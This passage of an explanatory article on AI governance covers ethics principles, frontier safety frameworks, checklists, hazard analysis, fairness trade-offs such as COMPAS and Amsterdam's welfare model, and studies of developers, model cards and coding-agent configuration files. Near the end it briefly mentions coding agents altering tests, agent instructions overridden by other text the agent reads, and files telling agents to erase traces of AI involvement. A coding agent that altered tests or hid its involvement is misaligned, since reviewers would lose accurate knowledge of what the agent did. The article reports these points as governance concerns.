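# Principles and checklists in AI governance: how ethics and safety frameworks become development work

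## What are principles, checklists and hazard analyses?

AI governance is the rules, institutions and working practices that companies and governments use to try to steer the development and use of AI systems. Much of it consists of documents. Some set out values, such as fairness or privacy, and others set out procedures, such as what to examine before a release, who signs and what to write down. The values come mostly from ethics and public policy, while the procedures draw on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers used checklists and hazard analyses long before anyone applied them to AI.

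A *principle* is a general statement of what AI development should respect or achieve, such as "AI systems should be fair", with no stated action or test. A *framework* is a published document that groups principles, commitments or processes for an organisation or sector to follow.

### Ethics principles and frontier safety frameworks

Most of the early AI ethics principles date from the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional societies, intergovernmental bodies, charities and one political party, among others. Google, IBM and an expert group appointed by the European Commission each had a set.

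The three researchers grouped the contents of the 84 documents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. There was also less agreement than the counts suggest, because the same word covered different demands. Under transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, others the system's limitations, and others how much money an organisation had invested in AI.

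Frontier safety frameworks came later and from fewer organisations. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Developers began publishing them in 2023. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) reports that 16 developers agreed to publish one after government summits on AI safety in the UK and South Korea. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve that have done so. The names vary, with Anthropic calling its document a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calling its own a Preparedness Framework, but Zhu finds that all of them set capability thresholds, describe evaluations to establish whether a model has crossed one, and state the consequence if it has. One of Google DeepMind's early thresholds was the ability to automate a cyber-attack from start to finish. The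 frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the European Union and California have since given them some legal force.

Ethics principles and frontier safety frameworks deal with partly different harms. The principles mostly concern how a system treats the people it affects, including whether it discriminates, whether it exposes their data and whether anyone is accountable for its mistakes. Most frontier frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Only a minority also cover harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Both aim to avoid harm, but a developer could follow its frontier framework fully and still leave most fairness and privacy questions unaddressed.

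The vocabularies have also diverged, at least at one company. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and its variants 687 times and "risk" 386 times. They used "ethics" and its variants seven times, the highest figure for any year. Word counts don't measure what the company's engineers did, but someone who searches a frontier developer's documents for "ethics" may miss most of what it has written about harm.

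### From principle to evidence

Several kinds of statement and work lie between a principle and a running system, each more specific than the one before. For example, a company that has adopted transparency as a principle might put a chat assistant on its website.

| Rung | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of what to respect or achieve | People should know when they are dealing with a machine. |
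| Requirement | A statement about a particular system that a check can show to be true or false | Every conversation opens with a notice that the assistant is an AI system. |
| Control | A technical or organisational measure that prevents a harm or limits it | The website's own code inserts the notice, so the model cannot leave it out. |
| Test | A procedure that shows whether the requirement holds | A script opens a conversation in every language on the site and blocks the release if a notice is missing. |
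| Evidence | The record that the company keeps | A dated log of the test run, with the software version and the name of the person who approved it. |

People often confuse neighbouring rungs. A requirement specifies what must be true, but not how to achieve it, so a notice printed above the chat window would meet the requirement in the table just as well as a notice in the first message. A control operates while the system runs, whereas the test in this example runs before release and shows whether the control works. Evidence is often a *structured artefact*, a document with a fixed form that engineers fill in and keep.

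The most meaning is lost in the first step, when a principle is turned into a requirement. In the documents that Jobin and colleagues read, transparency also included explanations of automated decisions and disclosure about data, and the notice covers neither. A test log with no failures would show that the company met its requirement on one version of the software, but the rest of the principle would be no closer to being met. Nothing in a principle forces a company to turn it into a requirement, either. Zhu summarizes an argument by the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt that ethics principles don't oblige anyone to act until some mechanism makes them enforceable.

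### Four uses of a checklist

A *checklist* is a prepared list of items or questions that people go through at a set point in the work, called the *pause point*. The work does not continue until somebody has gone through the list. In *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven (2000) defined a checklist more broadly, as any list of things to consider separately in order to perform a task, and sorted such lists by their logic. The order does not matter on a laundry list, but it does on a preflight checklist, since a pilot who reads an instrument before zeroing it gets a false reading. For arguments about AI, though, the layout of a list matters less than what people use it for, and there are at least four such uses.

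The oldest use of checklists is as a memory aid for known steps. Pilots and surgical teams already know how to do everything on their lists, but they can forget an item when they are tired, busy or interrupted. A list helps because someone has already settled what the right steps are, often in great detail. Scriven notes that a preflight checklist is highly specific to the type of aircraft.

In structural engineering, a checklist can instead serve as a prompt for a conversation. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes lists meant to ensure that the parties to a project have met and discussed its risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. A tick on such a list shows only that the discussion took place. Madaio and colleagues think this is a better model for AI ethics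 than the cockpit checklist, because people disagree about what fairness is and a simple technical action will often not remove the problem.

Another kind of checklist checks compliance with a standard, and somebody else has fixed the right answer to each item. Most of the AI ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues reviewed consisted of yes-or-no questions. One asked whether the organisation had a process to classify and assess the potential risks of its product. An honest "yes" shows that a process exists, but not that it has ever found anything. The format still has advantages. Koessler and Schuett (2023), who treat checklists as standardised questionnaires in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, value them because they let staff across a company evaluate the risk of routine decisions without referring each one to someone more senior.

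Finally, a checklist can list hazards that people have met before, so that the reader can search a new system for each of them. Software developers use lists in roughly this way during security inspections. How much a reader can find with such a list depends on the experience that went into it and on how concrete its items are. Scriven observed that the more abstract the items, the less specific knowledge a checklist contains. For example, "Check for harmful outcomes" gives the reader almost no specific knowledge of what to look for.

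One document can do more than one of these jobs. Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a fairness checklist that covers a product from the first idea through launch and later changes. The checklist directs teams to known fairness problems and also starts a conversation by having them seek out the concerns of different groups of people.

Much of the dispute over checklists in AI comes from confusing the four uses. Someone who defends an AI checklist by citing airline safety is thinking of a memory aid, while a critic who complains of box-ticking is thinking of a compliance check. Both may be right about their own kind of list without addressing the other's. The confusion is most harmful when people ask whether a checklist could replace a hazard analysis, because a list of known hazards does some of what a hazard analysis does, whereas a memory aid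 assumes that someone has already done the analysis.

### Hazards, hazard analysis and safety cases

In everyday English a hazard is anything dangerous. Safety engineers often use the word more narrowly, for a state of a system that can lead to harm under some outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this in *STPA Handbook* with a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind direction and the distance to the nearest city, so a release is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away and nobody is harmed. The plant's engineers do not control the wind or the distance, but they have some control over the release, so they focus on that.

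A hazard is also different from its causes. For a vehicle, failing to keep a safe distance from obstacles is a hazard, and brake failure is one possible cause. The same hazard can arise with working brakes, for example if software misjudges the distance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an international guide that defines a hazard more broadly, as a potential source of harm, which could include the faulty brake itself. The narrower definition suits AI better because an AI system can cause harm even when every component works as its designers intended.

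The harm can also be non-physical. Leveson and Thomas let an analysis start from any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the loss of sensitive information or of customer satisfaction. *Risk* combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be.

A *hazard analysis* is a systematic study of one system to find its hazards, their causes and the controls they need. There are many methods. Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard and traces it back to the failures that could cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis starts from a failing part and traces its effect on the whole system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, covers unsafe control actions and interactions as well as broken parts. Engineers usually record the results in a hazard log, which lists each hazard and what the organisation is doing about it.

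A hazard analysis covers one particular system because the hazards depend on where the system is used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The same robot therefore needs a separate analysis for each setting. McDermid and colleagues call this kind of work "downstream" safety, in contrast to the "upstream" safety of the frontier frameworks, which mostly examine what a model is capable of before anyone has settled where it will be used.

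Hazard analysis also produces requirements. Leveson and Thomas invert each hazard to get a requirement. If the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the requirement is that aircraft keep at least that separation. An engineer's requirements can therefore come from a principle or from a hazard analysis, and the two sources may produce different lists.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them. The argument draws on the hazard analysis, and a completed checklist may be one item of evidence. The standard is "acceptably safe" because some risk nearly always remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's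 nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their frontier frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is fit to release. In the older industries, the safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system is scrapped.

### The refund agent

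Our example is an invented but ordinary online shop that hands its customer service to an AI agent, which we call the refund agent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that needs fairly little help from people to plan a task with several steps and complete it, using tools and responding to its surroundings.

The customer writes to the agent in ordinary language, to ask where a parcel is or to demand money back. The agent is a language model together with the software that connects it to the shop's other systems. It reads the customer's messages, looks up records (addresses, past orders, payments, earlier complaints), writes replies, and can issue a refund by sending an instruction to the payment service. The payment service is conventional software that moves money when it receives a valid instruction. It has no access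 to the conversation behind that instruction. A human reviewer, who is an employee, can look at a refund before the money moves and approve or refuse it. The shop has yet to decide which refunds should go to the reviewer and how much of the conversation the reviewer should see.

Suppose the shop pays a frontier developer for access to the language model instead of training its own. Two documents are then relevant to the refund agent, though neither mentions refunds. One is the developer's frontier safety framework, which has thresholds for biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The other is a page of principles on the shop's website, where the shop promises fairness, privacy and human oversight.

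## Why does a principle not tell an engineer what to do?

An engineer who builds the refund agent from the principles on the shop's website still has to decide how long to keep the conversations and what would count as treating two customers unfairly. The principles allow many different answers.

Doctors work from four classic principles that are just as general: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. AI ethics has largely converged on a similar set. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this resemblance is misleading, because principles in medicine depend on four supports that AI development lacks.

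### What medicine has and AI development lacks

In medicine, doctors and patients may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to be healthy. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. The refund agent's customer wants money back, the shop wants to spend less on refunds, and the company behind the language model wants to sell access to it. Nobody's interests come first by default, so the parties have to bargain over what counts as fair. Mittelstadt allows that public bodies may have an implicit duty to the public, but a shop has none, and this seems as true now as in 2019.

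The second support is a long professional history, in which failures made doctors' duties more specific. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Software engineers have codes of ethics too, but Mittelstadt found them short, theoretical and thin on specific advice. There has been a little progress since then. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) mentions a professional association for AI ethicists and occasional summer schools, but judges that the field is only beginning to standardise its training. These changes also involve ethicists, who usually don't write the software.

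Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies work out what a principle requires in difficult cases, and hospitals write the results into policy. Doctors seldom refer to the principles when they make clinical decisions. AI development has gained many proposed methods since 2019, but it still lacks evidence that they work. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) sets out a three-step process for military AI, in which an independent ethics board interprets the principles. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes gates at each stage of a model's life, with measured thresholds that determine whether work may continue. Catapang set the criteria for a trial of the gates in advance but has not yet reported one.

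The fourth support, legal and professional accountability, has changed most. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. In 2019 AI developers faced little comparable, apart from data protection law. Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using AI to screen staff without a bias audit, according to the Lighthouse Reports investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The European Union's AI Act will require conformity assessments, human oversight and detailed documentation for high-risk systems once those rules take effect. However, these laws bind organisations, and most software engineers still need no licence to work. A duty to audit for bias also does not settle how bias should be defined.

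Three of the four things Mittelstadt finds missing in AI are therefore still largely missing, and the fourth is becoming less so. But his comparison with medicine mainly explains why AI has so little to fill the gap between principle and practice. It does not fully explain why the gap exists, since a doctor cannot work out a treatment from "do no harm" either. The rest of the explanation lies in the principles themselves.

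### Many readings, conflicts and hidden disagreement

A principle usually permits several readings. For the refund agent, fairness could mean that every group of customers has the same share of its requests granted, that honest customers in every group are equally likely to get a refund, or that two people with the same complaint get the same answer however well they write. An engineer could build the agent to meet any of these definitions. Mittelstadt counts fairness and dignity among the "essentially contested concepts", whose meaning depends on political and philosophical beliefs about which reasonable people disagree. A company can choose one reading and write it down, but Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, suspects that companies will choose whichever reading suits the product they have already decided to build.

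Principles also conflict, even when each has a settled meaning. Human oversight is a reason to show the shop's reviewer the whole conversation before a refund goes through, but privacy is a reason to hide some of it, since a customer may have mentioned an illness to explain a late return. The website does not rank the two principles, and no generally accepted ranking exists for the engineer to use. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) gives a case with higher stakes. A UK House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but may not be able to give such an explanation, so a hospital that followed the committee could lose patients whom an algorithm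 would have saved.

Finally, people can agree on the words of a principle and disagree about its substance. Almost everyone accepts that AI should benefit humanity, and Whittlestone and colleagues think this is because the phrase commits them to so little. Munn notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. A clearer definition would help an engineer who is unsure what a principle means, but it would end this kind of agreement. For example, a pledge not to develop technology for autonomous weapons specifies exactly what an engineer must refuse, but such pledges matter to only one sector and many people reject them.

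COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, caused a dispute of this last kind. Journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Each was right about its own measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no risk tool could have satisfied both measures for those defendants unless its predictions were nearly perfect.

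### Why a classifier cannot be fair in every sense

Suppose the shop adds a classifier that flags refund requests as probably dishonest, and the shop receives 1,000 requests from each of two groups of customers. In group A, 50% of the requests are dishonest, and in group B, 20% are. These shares, called *base rates*, are much too high for a real shop, but they make the arithmetic easy.

The classifier performs equally well for both groups on two common measures. Its *precision* is 0.8, so 80% of the requests it flags are dishonest. Its *true positive rate* is also 0.8, so it catches 80% of the dishonest requests. In group A, it catches 400 of the 500 dishonest requests. Those 400 are 80% of the requests it flags, so it flags 500 in total, including 100 from honest customers. The same calculation for group B gives 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones.

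| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest requests | 500 | 200 |
| Honest requests | 500 | 800 |
| Dishonest requests flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest requests flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of honest requests that the classifier flags. An honest customer in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the classifier appeared to treat the groups equally on the first two measures.

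The general formula follows from the same counting. Call the base rate p, the precision PPV (for positive predictive value), the true positive rate TPR and the false positive rate FPR. In a group of N requests, the classifier catches TPR × p × N dishonest ones. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N honest requests gives

FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × TPR

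Chouldechova states the same formula with the true positive rate written as one minus the false negative rate. In the example, the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false positive rates are 20% and 5%. If both groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier never flags an honest request or never catches a dishonest one. Improving the classifier equally for both groups would lower both false positive rates, but their ratio would stay at four to one.

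The shop can equalise the false positive rates only if it gives up another equality. It could set both rates at 5% and keep precision at 0.8, but the classifier would then catch only 100 of group A's 500 dishonest requests, compared with 160 of 200 in group B. Or it could set both rates at 20% and keep catching 80% of the dishonest requests in each group, but it would then flag 120 more honest customers in group B, and half of the flags in that group would be wrong. The principle "be fair" does not determine which equality to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends on what a flag does to a customer, for instance whether it means a short delay or an accusation.

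Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions. Within each group, scores should match actual rates, so that about 30% of the people who score 30%, for example, have the predicted property. People who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can approximately hold only if one of those is approximately true. The result applies however the scores are produced, so the shop could not avoid it by having its human reviewer do the scoring.

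In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The theorems are limited because they take the base rates as given. Reoffending in such data generally means a new arrest, so differences in policing could explain part of the gap in base rates.

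### Amsterdam's choice

Amsterdam had to make this choice for a model that predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the model's first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

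The model was biased against Dutch applicants on the first measure and against non-Dutch applicants on the other two. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. The city rejected the first because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

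That decision gave the engineers a target. They reweighted the training data until the wrong flags were spread almost evenly between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap on the first measure grew substantially. The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can still improve on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it describes such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

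The improvement did not carry over to a live pilot from June to August 2023, in which the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led mostly to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. In November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. Choosing a definition had turned "be fair" into something the engineers could test, but passing the test on old applications did not guarantee passing it on new ones. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, doubts that optimisation can prevent discrimination if nobody addresses the deeper causes.

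### The defence of principles

Munn concludes that AI principles are useless. They are meaningless because their terms are contested, isolated because the industry and its engineering courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because a company that breaks them suffers no penalty. Munn also calls them a dangerous distraction because the money and attention could go to more useful work, such as audits.

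Defenders of principles concede that many guidelines are vague and that none enforces itself. Their best reply is that no single measure of fairness suits every system, so a principle that named one would be wrong for some systems. A general principle can express the value, and a more detailed guideline can then oblige the developer to choose a measure, implement it and tell users about it. An outsider can check whether a company has done that. The obligation also gives the engineer something to do, though it leaves the choice of measure to the company. Defenders add that people can then decide whether to use the product. This is reasonable for an online shop but much less so for welfare applicants in Amsterdam, who cannot apply elsewhere.

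Defenders of guidelines say that law or certification should handle enforcement, so a guideline is not at fault for lacking penalties. They seem right, but they also concede Mittelstadt's point that principles *alone* are not enough.

Another defence is that principles are for more than giving instructions. Medical students hear "do no harm" repeatedly, although it is too obvious to teach them much and too broad to settle a hard case such as physician-assisted suicide. Repetition helps make it a professional norm, and norms guide people where no rule applies. They also affect how people follow rules. A doctor who respects patients' autonomy will make sure a patient understands an operation before signing the consent form, while one who thinks the doctor knows best may just collect the signature. On this view, AI needs both binding rules and principles, because engineers who share a rule's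 purpose will follow it better.

The evidence for that cultural effect is mixed. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work, and Munn cites a similar result for software developers. In the meta-analysis, codes did have an effect where organisations had embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. A page on the shop's website would probably change little unless managers acted on it.

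Whittlestone and colleagues keep principles as a starting point but want the field to focus on the tensions between them. One is between using data to improve a service and respecting the privacy of the people in the data. Google DeepMind and London's Royal Free Hospital faced this tension when they used patient records to try to detect kidney injury earlier. It matters whether a tension is strict, so that more of one value always means less of the other, or results from current tools and could disappear with better ones.

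The refund agent has examples of each. Its conflict between oversight and privacy is probably practical, since software could hide medical details from the reviewer and show the rest of the conversation. The conflict between fairness measures is strict as long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Somebody then has to choose, and Whittlestone and colleagues want the people affected to have a say, because a cost-benefit calculation can hide value judgements. This approach is more useful to an engineer than a list of principles because it leads to a specific question for a manager to answer.

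### Choices that nobody notices

Somebody has to notice that there is a choice to make before they can ask that question, and this is less likely when AI agents write the software. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a feature to a program and, in doing so, decides how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal details go into the logs and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. A developer then approves the change, perhaps without anyone having made these choices deliberately. Psychologists call people's failure to see the moral side of a decision *ethical fading*.

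Cheong and colleagues want to go beyond principlism, the approach that starts from a short list of principles. They object that principles conflict and that such lists leave out other traditions, including utilitarian and duty ethics. They reviewed 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents to find out what else matters, and sorted the concerns into eight themes. Their case against principlism is brief, and their results partly undercut it, because the most prominent concerns resembled the principles that AI guidelines already share. However, they judged that some less frequent concerns, such as ethical fading and deference to agents, apply most directly to software work. For example, a privacy principle is of little use to a developer who does not notice that an agent has chosen how long to keep customers' messages.

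The advice for software teams is much more concrete than a principle. A team following it would list the choices that an agent must refer to a human, and keep each agent-written change small enough for one reviewer to read. It would also back written instructions with automatic checks, watch for agents that alter the tests, and record who approved what. If coding agents built the refund agent, how long to store conversations would be an obvious choice to refer to a human. Nobody has yet tested the advice with software teams, and some of it rests on papers about different systems, such as negotiation chatbots and AI companions.

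## What do AI developers do with the principles they are given?

A principle that doesn't specify a task could still improve a developer's decisions by bringing ethics to mind. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The ACM intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions, but the researchers knew of no earlier test of whether it works as one.

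### An experiment with a code of ethics

The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and to decide what to do in 11 short cases. Most of the cases came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In one, participants could copy data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

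Participants who had seen the code of ethics did not differ significantly on any case from those who had not. One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

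This experiment provides only limited evidence against codes. The control group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. With about fifty professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The researchers checked whether the students had opened the code, but didn't check this for the professionals. Still, reading a code once probably has no large effect on such choices.

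Knowing about a real scandal may influence decisions more than principles do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had chosen to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the study didn't assign students to know about the case, and people who follow such news may differ from those who don't.

### Developers who build on other people's models

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that someone else trained, as the online shop does with its refund agent. They later changed "AI Safety" in the title to "AI Failures" because the developers they interviewed mostly talked about concrete faults such as invented answers and leaked data. The current version analyses 16 interviews instead of 18 because two produced nothing useful. It still includes the survey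 of 86 practitioners and the comparison with 874 entries in a public database of AI incidents.

Awareness was high. On average, respondents rated each of eight concerns above 4.2 out of 5 for importance. For example, 97% thought it very or extremely important to check for harmful, biased or private content in the data used to adapt a model.

Developers responded to these concerns in widely different ways. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for failures. Some combined automated scoring with human review, while others asked the model a few randomly chosen questions and read the answers. Only five described looking into a model's known risks, and only three described working out who would use the software and what might be sensitive for them. One said that many people choose Meta's models and don't need to think much about the ethical side. For the refund agent, these early steps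 would include asking which customers might struggle to explain a complaint in writing. A team that skipped them might never test how the agent handles those customers.

The finding about early steps comes only from the interviews. The survey left these steps out because Gao and colleagues kept it short by concentrating on practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned. Some interviewees may also have taken these steps without mentioning them.

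Guidance was scattered and often vague. One developer worked under a rule against any "untrusted third-party library" that did not define "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Company policy required another developer to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a third worked in a small team that had only a verbal agreement not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office. Madaio and colleagues had already found that fairness work in companies was often ad hoc. In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed that interpreting risk policies was a challenge. They agreed with nearly every challenge listed, so it means little that staff shortages and poor model documentation scored highest.

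The incident database gives some idea of what goes wrong after release. An incident could count under several headings.

| Type of failure | Share of 874 incidents | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 50.3% | 4.27 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 32.4% | 4.24 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 30.9% | 4.21 |
| Malicious use | 27.7% | 4.35 |
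| Leaks of private data from the model | 2.1% | 4.55 |

Irresponsible use includes relying too heavily on a system, as when a company let software dismiss employees without human oversight. The surveyed developers rated it the least important concern, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it gets too little attention. The survey only slightly supports this, since 81% still called it very or extremely important. The incident database also cannot show which of the respondents' practices fail, because its incidents involve other developers' systems and the public may never hear about a data leak.

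The interview evidence is also limited. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 13 attended an interview. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. All 18 described their own work, which the researchers did not observe.

### What is left of the guidelines in a model card

Developers who want to know a model's risks usually start with its *model card*, a document that the model's creator publishes alongside it. Google researchers proposed the format in 2019, with sections on intended use, performance and ethical considerations. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined how much of the advice in ethics guidelines appears in these cards. They compiled 43 requirements for what a model's documentation should explain, drawing on 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, ten model cards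 and three earlier studies of cards. They recorded which of these documents covered each requirement.

| Document | Requirements covered, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| European Commission's assessment list, the most complete guideline | 34 |
| IBM's template, Fact Sheets | 24 |
| Google's model card template | 20 |
| University of Bristol's template for explainability | 6 |
| Five cards that earlier studies had praised, taken together | 13 |
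| Five cards of popular models, taken together | 11 |

Across all ten cards, 15 of the 43 requirements appear at least once. Every card includes some information about the quality of the training data, the training process or the test results, and nearly every card describes intended uses. Although 21 of the 26 guidelines call for developers to explain how a model gives reasons for its output, none of the cards does so. None covers privacy protection or how a person could override the model. Some cards include a warning that the model may be biased but don't explain how the developers looked for bias or tried to reduce it.

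More than half of the losses occur before anyone fills in a card, because Google's template omits 23 of the 43 requirements. A developer could complete every section and still leave those 23 out. Some omissions are reasonable, such as the requirement to explain how users learn that they are dealing with an AI system. For the refund agent, that is the shop's job, because the model's developer doesn't control the chat window.

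Ten cards are too few to estimate how common each omission is, and a developer may have tested for bias without mentioning it in the card. But the shop can't rely on a test it doesn't know about. It would have to test for bias itself or trust the developer, and the interviews suggest that some teams trust the developer.

### Ethics in the instructions for coding agents

Coding agents write a growing share of software. Developers guide them with *configuration files*, which the agents read as they work. Some files apply to a whole project, while others, called skills, commands or subagents, cover particular tasks. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 of these files, from 8,893 public software projects on GitHub, for the eight ethics principles that the Australian government published in 2019.

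Two language models sorted the files, and the researchers checked the models' sorting against their own reading of a sample of 1,055. They found statements matching at least one principle in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

| Principle | Share of files | A typical instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting or publishing anything |
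| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Summarise the changes and report what failed |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and keys out of code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid irreversible steps and test every change |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text translatable and support screen readers |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people reject or undo the agent's choices |
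| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Keep the user's own intent and style |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the extra work for volunteer maintainers |

The 39.4% share probably overstates how often developers think about ethics, because the researchers counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, whatever the motive. A programmer who keeps passwords out of the code may just be following good engineering practice. Still, the files are evidence that principles are not too abstract for engineers to use, since the instructions are specific and some come from experience. One project's settings block a command that discards changes, with a note that the command had destroyed work several times.

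The principles become much narrower in these files. Gao and colleagues read a sample of files for each principle. None of the 93 files on fairness addressed discrimination or bias. Of the 95 on accountability, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 called for anyone to review the finished work. Across all eight principles, 57% of the sampled files named developers, maintainers or other project members, while 20% named end users or society. Developers disagreed about whether the agent should disclose that AI had helped to write the code. Of the 15 files that addressed this, six included instructions to remove any trace of AI's involvement.

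These gaps matter more when agents write much of the code, since developers may approve choices they never noticed. If the shop's file covers only translation and screen readers, an agent that builds the classifier for dishonest refund requests may never compare its false positive rates across customer groups.

Nobody has yet tested whether agents follow the ethical instructions in these files. An instruction in ordinary language is an unreliable control, because other text the agent reads can override it. A *hook*, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, can instead block a forbidden action, such as a change that contains a password. Hooks, permission settings and connections to outside tools made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements, although the search may have missed constraints that developers wrote as code.

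### How independent assessors score frontier frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than ethics principles because their capability thresholds and evaluations give engineers something to test. But someone must still decide which tasks count as evidence and what result is too high.

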